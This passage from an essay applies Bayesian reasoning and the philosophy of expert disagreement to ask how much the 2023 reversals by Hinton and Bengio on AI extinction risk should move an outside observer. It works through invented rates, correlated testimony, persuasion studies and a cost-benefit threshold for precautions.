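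That happens because the researchers who kept their views are evidence too. Each has a Bayes factor of 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.96, which is too weak for anyone to write an article about. But all 94 together have a factor of about 0.02, which reduces the combined factor for the six reversals from 3⁶, or 729, to 14.5.

An observer therefore learns far more from a count than from a headline, provided he counts the right group. If 300 researchers rather than 100 were prominent enough to make the news, the same six reversals would favour the *absence* of danger by almost 290 to 1, because six out of 300 is exactly the 2% expected if AI were harmless. Newspapers report the six reversals, but not how many other researchers they would have written about. The result also depends heavily on the invented rates. If the chance of a reversal without danger were 4% instead of 2%, six out of 100 would favour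 danger by only about 1.6 to 1.

Surveys come closest to a real count, since they include people who haven't changed their minds. Among famous researchers, the winners of the 2018 Turing Award make a reasonable small sample, because the prize committee chose them without knowing who would later become alarmed. Two of the three, Hinton and Bengio, did. At the invented rates, the combined factor for all three is 3 × 3 × 0.96, or about 8.6. This number deserves a little suspicion, since someone who already knows the outcome can look for a list that suits his argument. It is also valid only if Hinton and Bengio changed their minds independently.

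### What Hinton and Bengio had in common

Bengio credited Hinton's Cambridge talk for his own expectation that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman. On this point Bengio was passing on Hinton's argument, though he was well able to check it.

Other parts of his reversal depended less on Hinton. He had tried ChatGPT himself, and he signed the pause letter two months before the Cambridge talk.

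But the two men were still reacting to the same few models. If the approach behind GPT-4 stalls well short of human-level AI, both will have been wrong for the same reason, as will everyone else it impressed. Two doctors can independently make the same wrong diagnosis because they read the same bad X-ray. Similarly, a researcher who relied on different evidence would provide a better second opinion, even if they were less distinguished.

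Signatures on an open letter are also not fully independent, because organisers find signatories partly through people they know. David Krueger, who proposed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, came from Bengio's lab, and Ilya Sutskever, who signed it, had been Hinton's student. Signatories all endorse the same text, so their agreement on the wording adds no evidence. A list of signatures also omits those who read the letter and declined to sign, so, like news coverage, it doesn't show what share of researchers agreed.

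### Information cascades

In an *information cascade*, people can see what others decided but not why, and they follow those decisions even when their own evidence points the other way. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named it in 1992.

Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely, and that each researcher privately gets a clue that is right two times in three. The researchers announce their opinions one after another. The first two each follow their own clue, even if the second's clue conflicts with the first's announcement. If both announce danger, the third can infer that both their clues pointed to danger. Those two clues outweigh hers even if it points to safety, so she announces danger too. The fourth learns nothing from her announcement, because she would have made it whatever her clue was. He is therefore in the same position she was, so he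 and everyone after him also announce danger.

If AI is safe, the first two clues will both be wrong one time in nine, and then all 100 researchers will announce danger. If AI is dangerous, the first two clues will both be right four times in nine, with the same result. The first two announcements therefore have a Bayes factor of 4, and the other 98 add nothing to it. This happens even though every researcher is honest and makes the best use of what he can see.

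The cascade model fits a signature better than it fits Hinton's or Bengio's reversal. Someone who signs a one-sentence statement reveals his decision but not his reasons, and cascades start when people see only each other's decisions. Hinton and Bengio explained their reasons at length, so colleagues could examine them. LeCun did and wasn't persuaded, so the field did not simply follow its most famous members. A cascade is also fragile because it rests on very little evidence, and one person who publishes a strong contrary finding can end it.

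### When a second expert adds something

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a second expert's agreement with a first is further evidence for a claim only if, given the first expert's belief, the second would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. A disciple who accepts whatever his guru believes will agree in either case. His agreement therefore has a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it adds no evidence, and the same is true for 10,000 more disciples like him.

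The second expert can meet the condition even if she has heard of the first. If a colleague checks an argument and endorses it 80% of the time when its conclusion is true and 40% of the time when it is false, her endorsement doubles the odds that the conclusion is true. Her endorsement is evidence even though the argument came from someone else, because she might have rejected it.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that dependence often weakens the evidence from experts' agreement less than people assume. An expert can rely on a colleague while judging how reliable that colleague is, watching for evidence against the belief, and taking responsibility for defending it. Lackey calls this *autonomous dependence* and thinks that agreement reached this way can still count as additional evidence. Experts who rely on one another are usually much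 more like this than like disciples.

This is right about Bengio, who has worked on neural networks since 1986 and could have found an obvious flaw in Hinton's comparison of computers with brains. LeCun's dissent also makes Bengio's agreement more informative, because it shows that Hinton's closest peers didn't endorse him automatically. But if everyone who works on neural networks tends to overrate them, Bengio could check Hinton's argument carefully and still miss the same error. Lackey's standard describes how responsibly an expert behaves, but an outsider mostly needs to know whether the expert would have disagreed if the claim were false, which is what Goldman's standard depends on.

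### How many reversals there really are

Statisticians have a formula for measurements whose errors tend to coincide. If *n* measurements are equally precise and the errors of each pair have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

All *n* measurements count in full if *r* is 0, and they count as one if *r* is 1. An observer can use the same formula as a rule of thumb for expert opinions.

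Suppose five researchers whom the observer named in advance all reverse, and each reversal has a Bayes factor of 3. If he treats the reversals as independent, the combined factor is 3⁵ = 243, and his credence rises from 5% to 93%. With a correlation of 0.6, the five count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent reversals. The combined factor is then about 5 (3 to the power of 1.47), and his credence rises to only about 21%.

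More reversals from the same circle would barely raise the observer's estimate, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.67 here, however large *n* gets. Even a thousand would leave him at about 25%. One more reversal by an independent researcher would multiply the factor by 3 and take him from 21% to 44%. Looking for a researcher with different evidence and different friends is therefore much more useful than collecting more reversals from the same circle. By this formula, the two Turing Award winners who reversed their views count as 1.25 independent reversals, which lowers the earlier factor of 8.6 to about 3.8.

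Using the effective number as an exponent is only a heuristic. The formula is exact for the precision of an average, but a reversal either happens or doesn't, and the correlation between each pair isn't enough to determine how likely all five are to reverse together. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the other four copy the first researcher and a 40% chance that all five decide independently. Each pair then has a correlation of exactly 0.6. But five independent reversals are so rare that if all five reverse, the other four almost certainly copied the first. The factor is therefore 3, the same as for one researcher, and the observer's credence rises to 14% instead of the 21% given by the heuristic.

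Nobody has measured *r* for AI researchers either. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the rule of thumb gives 39%, and if it is 0.9, the rule gives 15%. All of these results are far below 93%, so accounting for the correlation matters more than knowing its exact value.

### The environmentalist who changed his mind

Audiences don't do these calculations, and a convert may persuade them for reasons that have little to do with how much evidence he provides. The best direct test concerns genetically modified (GM) crops. Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who had helped lead the movement against them, told the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013 that he had been wrong. In *Conversion messages and attitude change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) used excerpts from that speech to test whether a conversion persuades people better than ordinary advocacy, and why.

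There were two plausible explanations for why a convert might be more persuasive. Listeners may trust him more because admitting a mistake in front of his old allies hurts him. Or his message may seem better argued because he has to present his old view along with the new one. Earlier research pointed to trust. In a 1975 experiment by Levine and Valle, people rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably as a speaker against drink than a lifelong teetotaller.

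In 2017 Lyons and colleagues showed 727 American adults one of three videos at random.

- In the first, 90 seconds long, Lynas only gave arguments for GM crops, for instance that they need less insecticide and benefit farmers in poor countries.
- In the second, which was about as long, he listed what he used to believe, called it myth, and gave the same arguments as corrections.
- The third ran for over three minutes. It added how he had changed his mind, by noticing that he defended the science on climate change while ignoring it on GM crops, and then reading the research.

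Both conversion videos made the arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. People who found the arguments stronger also thought better of GM crops. The team estimated that the increase in perceived argument strength improved attitudes by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. Viewers of the second video rated Lynas's credibility only 0.02 points higher than viewers of the plain one did, and viewers of the third rated it 0.13 points higher. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The long explanation of how he changed his mind had no measurable effect beyond that of the short version.

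This seems reassuring at first. The audience paid attention to what Lynas said, and doesn't seem to have thought he must be right because he had given something up by changing sides.

The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than the paper's subtitle, "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals", suggests. Although the speaker in the plain video didn't mention changing his mind, 54% of its viewers said he had, compared with just over 90% for the other two videos. So the comparison was partly between people who all believed they had heard a convert. The team also asked viewers for their opinions of GM crops before asking about the arguments. Some may have rated the arguments highly because they had just said they liked GM crops, rather than coming to like the crops because of the arguments.

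A bigger problem is that no video showed a lifelong supporter of GM crops rebutting the myths, so we can't tell how much the conversion contributed. The second and third videos answered objections that the first left out, and a lifelong supporter could have answered the same objections. In a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the team had worked, Lyons attributed the effect to the "two-sided nature" of the message.

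The same team got different results in a follow-up, *Improving GM Consensus Acceptance Through Reduced Reactance* (Hasell, Lyons and colleagues, 2020). Stories linking GM food to climate science generally worked better than stories without the link or messages without a story. They worked especially well on environmentalists, apparently because they provoked less *reactance*, the resistance people feel when someone pushes them toward an opinion. In the first study, the climate explanation had made no difference and environmentalists had responded much like everyone else. The team called its new evidence modest.

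Lynas moved toward a scientific consensus and told people they could relax, while Hinton moved toward alarm on a question that divides his field. These differences could matter, because Lyons and colleagues warn that a conversion in the other direction might work differently.

### Audiences that heard the warnings

In the June 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, Bengio and Max Tegmark faced LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, and the audience voted before and after. About two thirds agreed with Bengio's side beforehand. A clear majority still did afterwards, but the sceptics had gained 3% of the audience according to Munk Debates (2023), or 4% according to the blog Global Nerdy. The sceptics therefore won by the usual rule for such debates, which is that the side that gains votes wins.

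Having a famous convert on stage didn't produce a large shift toward his side in the audience, but the vote is poor evidence of anything more than that. Two thirds were already on Bengio's side, so more people could leave it than join it. A net change of 3 points also doesn't mean that only 3% changed their minds, since 10% could have moved one way and 7% the other. Bengio had a partner and two capable opponents, so nobody can separate the effect of his reversal from that of everything else the audience heard.

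An event at Harvard in March 2026 moved its audience more, though the speaker was not a convert. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the moderator, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and the rest left it unchanged.

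These results don't show that Soares persuades people better than Bengio. Soares had no opponent, about half of the roughly 180 people present aren't in the matched results, and some of the others may have felt they should give a higher number after an hour on the subject. Responses differed by familiarity, apparently because newcomers were hearing the argument for the first time, while people who knew it well had already taken it into account. Ten experts are too few to show that experts really moved down, but a famous reversal might similarly have its largest effect on the people least able to judge it.

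Outside such halls, the effect of famous names is unclear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings, including the statement of May 2023, increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that talk of extinction may be the wrong way to engage people. *Paper Summary*, which describes a study of the American and Dutch public, reports that awareness of the risk rose after people saw media items about it, one of them a video of Elon Musk. Even if Musk's video had raised awareness the most, that wouldn't show that people were responding to Musk, because media items differ in what they say as well as in who says it.

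No published experiment seems to have attributed the same AI warning to a convert for some people and to a lifelong critic for others. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Half of each group could get a version that answers the main objections and half a version that doesn't, which would also settle the question the Lynas videos left open. Until somebody does this, nobody knows whether Hinton's audience believes him because he changed his mind, because he won a Nobel Prize, or because his argument about digital copies is good.

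## How far a reversal should move an outside observer

A change of mind gives listeners information that a lifelong opinion doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about extinction since the 2000s and would almost certainly have continued if GPT-4 had been a disappointment, so people could learn very little about GPT-4 from his warnings in 2023. They could learn more from Bengio's, because he had planned to keep making AI more capable and probably would have if the new models had been worse.

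The size of the change matters too. Someone whose credence has always been 50% needn't have seen any evidence, but someone whose credence rises from 5% to 50% must have seen evidence with a Bayes factor of 19, unless they are also correcting an old mistake.

The evidence that changes a convert's mind also has to outweigh his interest in keeping his old view. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues that shows how strong such interests can be. Among reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly. But readers have good reason to believe an unfavourable report sponsored by a company. Hinton and Bengio similarly spoke against their own interests when they said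 that the work behind their reputations might be dangerous.

### Why he was wrong before

A researcher who publicly reverses his view admits that he misjudged the subject for years. How far this should lower observers' trust in him depends on the kind of mistake he made. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) distinguishes between the information and the judgment that people rely on in an adviser. For example, nobody should adopt the forecast of a weather forecaster who is obviously drunk, even if she has all the data.

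A researcher who was wrong because he lacked information may be as good a judge as ever. Chollet, for example, shortened his timeline after a new kind of model did well on a test he had built. Hinton and Bengio lacked information too, but they also made errors of judgment. Bengio had known Russell's argument about control for years, and Hinton could have compared digital copies with brains long before 2023. A listener has to ask whether their judgment has improved since then or only their conclusions have changed.

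Errors that people haven't admitted should count too, though. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate as a language model generates text led people to expect too little of these models, and he has announced no reversal. An observer who marks people down only for the errors they admit will end up trusting the most stubborn. If the converts are right now, Russell's judgment looks best, because he reached much the same conclusion before capable chatbots existed. But someone who always expects the worst would also have reached that conclusion early.

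An invented example shows how large the discount for poor judgment can be. Suppose that half of all researchers are careful and half are impressionable. If the danger is real, a careful researcher has a 40% chance of reversing, and if it isn't, he never does. An impressionable one has a 20% chance either way. A listener who can't tell them apart should put the chance of a reversal at

- if the danger is real: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%
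- if it isn't: 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 20% = 10%

The Bayes factor is only 3, even though a reversal by someone who was certainly careful would prove the danger. If the listener were 80% sure that the researcher was careful, the chance of a reversal would be 36% if the danger were real and 4% if it were not, and the factor would be 9. It therefore helps to look at how a convert reasoned before he changed his mind. Bengio set a test for language understanding in 2016, which is some evidence that he was careful.

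### What the convert is an expert in

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layman can use when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts side with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests, and their track records. Prizes and degrees show what qualified people think, but only about the work they assessed. Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the prize committee didn't assess anyone's forecasts.

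These researchers' expertise is most relevant to what neural networks can do. It is less relevant to timelines, which also depend on money, chips, electricity and ideas that nobody has had yet, and least relevant to how governments will react and how future AI systems will behave.

Goldman also distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many truths about the main questions in a field and can use them to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert only has to know the existing evidence and arguments, and what leading researchers make of them. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert on loss of control in the strong sense, and many machine-learning researchers don't qualify even in the weak one. In Field's survey, 33% of respondents had at most heard of the "AI alignment problem" (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), compared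 with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the literature on AI's dangers much better, but were slightly less familiar with some machine-learning concepts. An observer who wants expertise in both safety and machine learning may have to consult different people.

Forecasting is another separate skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Models did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than both groups had predicted.

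These results are a reason to prefer AI experts to good general forecasters on what models will be able to do in a few years. They are much weaker evidence about whom to trust on extinction by 2100, for which the median AI expert's estimate in the tournament was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, and the AI experts' advantage was also on such questions.

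Goldman thinks that track records may be a layman's best evidence, and that a layman can check one without becoming an expert. In his example, few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. People who repeatedly get such things right must know something that others don't. Claims about capability have become checkable because anyone can now try the systems that Bengio thought in 2016 were far off. Forecast dates for AGI will become checkable later. A forecast of an irreversible loss of control could be confirmed only after the loss had happened, which would be too late for the confirmation to help anyone.

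Goldman adds that a correct answer is most impressive when many answers were possible, as when a doctor finds the right medicine among thousands. "AI will soon get much better" is close to a yes-or-no prediction, so Hinton and Bengio deserve only modest credit for getting it right after 2023.

Someone who can't judge the arguments can still see whether experts answer them. If one expert rebuts every point and his opponent doesn't answer the rebuttals, Goldman takes that as some sign that the first expert knows more. Readers can apply this test to Bengio's long 2024 reply to his critics by checking whether LeCun or others answered it. Goldman warns against giving much credit for quick, polished answers, which may only show practice in debating.

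### When the listener already has the evidence

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two broad ways to decide between experts, which are to judge the question yourself or to judge the experts. Goldman chose the second, because experts' training gives them too great an advantage on the question itself. AI is partly an exception, since millions of people have used the systems that startled the researchers who changed their views. A listener learns less from a researcher's testimony the more of his evidence she already has.

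Suppose a man phones home and his daughter tells him that the balcony thermometer shows 30 degrees. He should believe her. Once he gets home and reads it himself, her report adds almost nothing beyond confirming that he read it correctly, because both readings come from the same thermometer and shouldn't count as two measurements.

A listener may also know things that the expert didn't. Elga imagines that he trusts a forecaster's judgment completely, but has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. If she gives a 5% chance of rain, he shouldn't adopt her 5%. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, if *P* is his probability, *P′* is hers, *H* is the claim and *X* is his extra information, then

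*P*(*H*, given that she has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*, given *X*)

Someone watching Hinton's May 2023 interviews today should ask what Hinton would have said if he had known about the attack on Hugging Face, the growth in METR's time horizons, and the more than three years that would pass without a catastrophe. Hinton still gives interviews, so the viewer can check his recent ones instead of guessing.

But Elga thinks that hardly anyone deserves complete trust. If his forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. A listener who finds an AI takeover about as absurd will likewise respond to Hinton's warning by lowering her opinion of him instead of raising her estimate of the danger. Whether that is reasonable depends on how good her reasons were for finding a takeover absurd.

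### Should equals meet in the middle?

An expert's opinion can still matter to an observer who has seen all the expert's evidence, because the observer may have misread it. Philosophers disagree about how much the opinion matters, and they mostly study the simplest case, in which two equally good judges reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now find the two answers about equally likely. Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the *equal weight view*. Under this rule, a person estimates, before thinking the question through, her chance of being right if she and her friend were to disagree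 in such circumstances. Once they do disagree, that estimate should be her probability that she is right.

Elga supports the rule with an example about a long series of horse races. Two friends whom everyone considers equally good at judging a close finish often disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them gives herself a 70% chance of being right each time they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will believe she was right about 70 times and is therefore the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga thinks this is absurd, and it is hard to see how she could defend her conclusion.

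Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people were arguing about. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 30%, but both carelessly arrive at 80%. Under the equal weight view, they can learn that they agree and reasonably stay at 80%. Kelly thinks agreement alone can't make a badly supported opinion reasonable. In his *total evidence view*, the original evidence always counts, along with what each person concluded from it.

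Kelly thinks people should give some weight to the opinions of those who disagree with them, though how much varies from case to case. If a mathematician has a valid proof and many colleagues, one after another, call it invalid, she should become less sure of it, even though they are all wrong. If a friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, her opinion counts for almost nothing. If a very large number of equally good judges independently reach the same answer, their agreement can outweigh almost anything else.

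The two views have the same implication for a listener whose only evidence is the experts' opinions, because Kelly also thinks that opinions decide the matter in that case. If she trusts Hinton and LeCun equally, she should end up somewhere between them. Hinton's own estimate in 2024 was above 50%, and LeCun's is effectively zero, according to Field, so the average would be around 25%. That number depends heavily on whom she asks. Adding the median superforecaster's 0.38% would lower it to 17%.

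The views differ for a listener who has studied the arguments. Suppose she has noticed that Hinton's count of connections doesn't show that networks learn better than brains from the same experience. If that criticism is correct, Kelly would let her keep most of her confidence in it. Elga would first ask how likely she was to be right in a disagreement with Hinton about neural networks, and the chance is probably low.

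Elga's question is the safer guide on technical matters, because a beginner who has misunderstood something feels as sure as one who hasn't. Kelly accepts that people can't always tell whether they have judged the evidence well. But his view works better when a listener can check a step completely, for example by redoing a sum or spotting a missing premise. Several arguments about AI risk contain such steps.

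Elga also explains why informed people can continue to disagree strongly. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equally good judge of abortion. Hinton and LeCun likewise disagree about whether language models understand anything and whether intelligence leads to domination, so each has reasons to trust the other less about catastrophe. An outsider can discount an expert's view on these grounds only if he has well-founded opinions on the related questions himself. Otherwise he could dismiss any expert by first disagreeing with them about a related question.

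### One reversal and three listeners

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three listeners have each considered everything they know and put the chance that AI will escape human control with catastrophic results at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. They then hear that a leading researcher has reversed his view and now takes the danger seriously.

| Listener | Bayes factor | New odds | New credence |
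|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing of recent models | 3 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| Has used recent models | 1.5 | 1.5 to 19 | 7.3% |
| Has used them and studied the arguments | 1.1 | 1.1 to 19 | 5.5% |

The first listener thinks the researcher had a 30% chance of reversing if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the reversal triples the odds that the danger is real. The second listener knows how impressive the models are, and that impressive models would startle researchers even if they were harmless. She therefore raises the 10% to 20%, and the reversal multiplies her odds by only 1.5. The third also knows the arguments that convinced the researcher, and thinks they would have convinced him almost as often if they were wrong. His reversal still gives her some evidence about how an experienced person weighs those arguments.

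The factor of 1.1 assumes that the third listener is a good judge of what she has read. If she follows Elga and considers the researcher a better judge, she might use a factor of 2, which would raise her estimate to 9.5%.

A well-informed listener can update by a small factor and still reasonably be more worried than someone who updates by a large one. All three listeners started at 5% only to keep the comparison simple. If using the models had already raised the second listener to 15%, the reversal would take her to about 21%, well above the first listener's 13.6%. Her factor would be small because she had already learned from the models most of what she could learn from the reversal.

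An observer who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to conclude from one reversal that catastrophe is more likely than not. If the researcher had a 30% chance of reversing when the danger is real, the chance of reversing when it isn't would have to be below 1.6%. A chance that low is hard to believe, because a demonstration can startle researchers and a friend can influence them.

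### The laureate who did not move

A listener should also count the researchers who heard the same arguments and kept their views. At rates of 30% and 10%, a researcher has a 70% chance of staying put if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor for staying put is

0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78

In the earlier example with 100 researchers and reversal rates of 6% and 2%, the factor for staying put was 0.96. Rates of 30% and 10% have the same ratio, but because reversals are more common, staying put is stronger evidence. At these rates, it takes between four and five researchers who stay put to offset the evidence from one who reverses.

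Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio changed their views and LeCun didn't. For the listener who knows nothing about recent models, the combined factor is 3 × 3 × 0.78, or about 7, if the two reversals are independent, and her credence rises from 5% to about 27%. If they count as only 1.25 reversals, the figure given by the formula for shared evidence at a correlation of 0.6, the factor falls to about 3.1 and her credence to 14%, almost the same as after a single reversal.

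The discount may sometimes be too large. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle about experts who depend on one another isn't true in general. For instance, someone who carefully chooses which expert to follow provides some evidence that the expert is reliable. But Hinton and Bengio still relied on the same few models, which remain shared evidence however carefully each man chose whom to believe.

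The next table leaves out the discount and shows how halving or doubling one input at a time changes the 27%.

| Input | Original value | Less alarming value | Result | More alarming value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener's starting credence | 5% | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 44% |
| Chance of reversing if the danger is real | 30% | 15% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Chance of reversing if it isn't | 10% | 20% | 9% | 5% | 58% |

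The chance of a false alarm, meaning a reversal when there is no danger, has the largest effect. Raising the chance of a reversal when the danger is real makes Hinton's and Bengio's reversals stronger evidence of danger, but it also makes LeCun's refusal to move stronger evidence against it, so the two effects partly cancel. Changing the chance of a false alarm has no such offset. People also think about this number least, because they have to imagine Hinton and Bengio giving the same interviews in a world where AI is safe.

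An observer who takes her starting credence from AI Impacts' survey of researchers should use the 2022 result, even though the median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. By October 2023 many respondents would have heard Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, so starting from their answers and then adding the two reversals would count the reversals twice.

The choice of people matters as much as any of these inputs. Suppose the listener adds seven equally prominent researchers to the three laureates, and none of the seven changed their views. The factor drops from 7 to about 1.2, and her credence is only 6%. If she adds only people she remembers from the news, most will be converts, and the result will be far too high.

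### Invented numbers and small probabilities

These rates are invented, so 27% is not a measurement. The range from 9% to 58% better summarizes what a listener who starts near 5% can learn from the three laureates, though even that range does not account for the evidence they share. Writing the rates down is still useful because readers can dispute them. Someone who says that Hinton's reversal changed everything, or that it means nothing, is also assuming how often researchers raise false alarms, but without stating the assumption.

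The calculation is useful mainly because some of its results hold for any plausible rates. One reversal can't move a reasonable person from 5% to near certainty, and the researchers who kept their views are always evidence too. The objection does apply to anyone who picks the rates after seeing the results they produce. A listener can guard against this by writing down the rates before looking up who reversed.

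Another objection is that none of this matters, because even a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act, whatever the experts say. Bengio takes a similar view when he calls a 1% chance of something terrible unacceptable. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on the risk. It is worth taking if

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance it removes × size of the loss > cost

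Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. A precaution that does 1 unit of harm and halves the chance of catastrophe is worth taking if that chance is above 2%, because at 2% it prevents an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm. Outside testing of new models might be such a precaution. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should support it before hearing of any reversal, and should still support it if Hinton returns to his earlier view.

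A precaution that removes the same share of the risk but has a downside of 10 units, perhaps a halt of several years, is worth taking only if the risk is above 20%. Here the laureates' reversals can change the decision, because a listener who counts them as independent reaches 27% and should support the halt. A listener who allows for their shared evidence reaches 14% and should not.

Some people consider extinction so much worse than any drawback of a precaution that their threshold for acting is close to zero. For them, the reversals of 2023 did not change what to do, since a small chance was already reason enough in 2019. But the same threshold applies to every other danger that could end humanity, including any that a precaution might create. A halt to AI development, for example, could raise the risk of extinction if it handed the lead to a more careless developer. People still need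 to estimate both risks to compare them.
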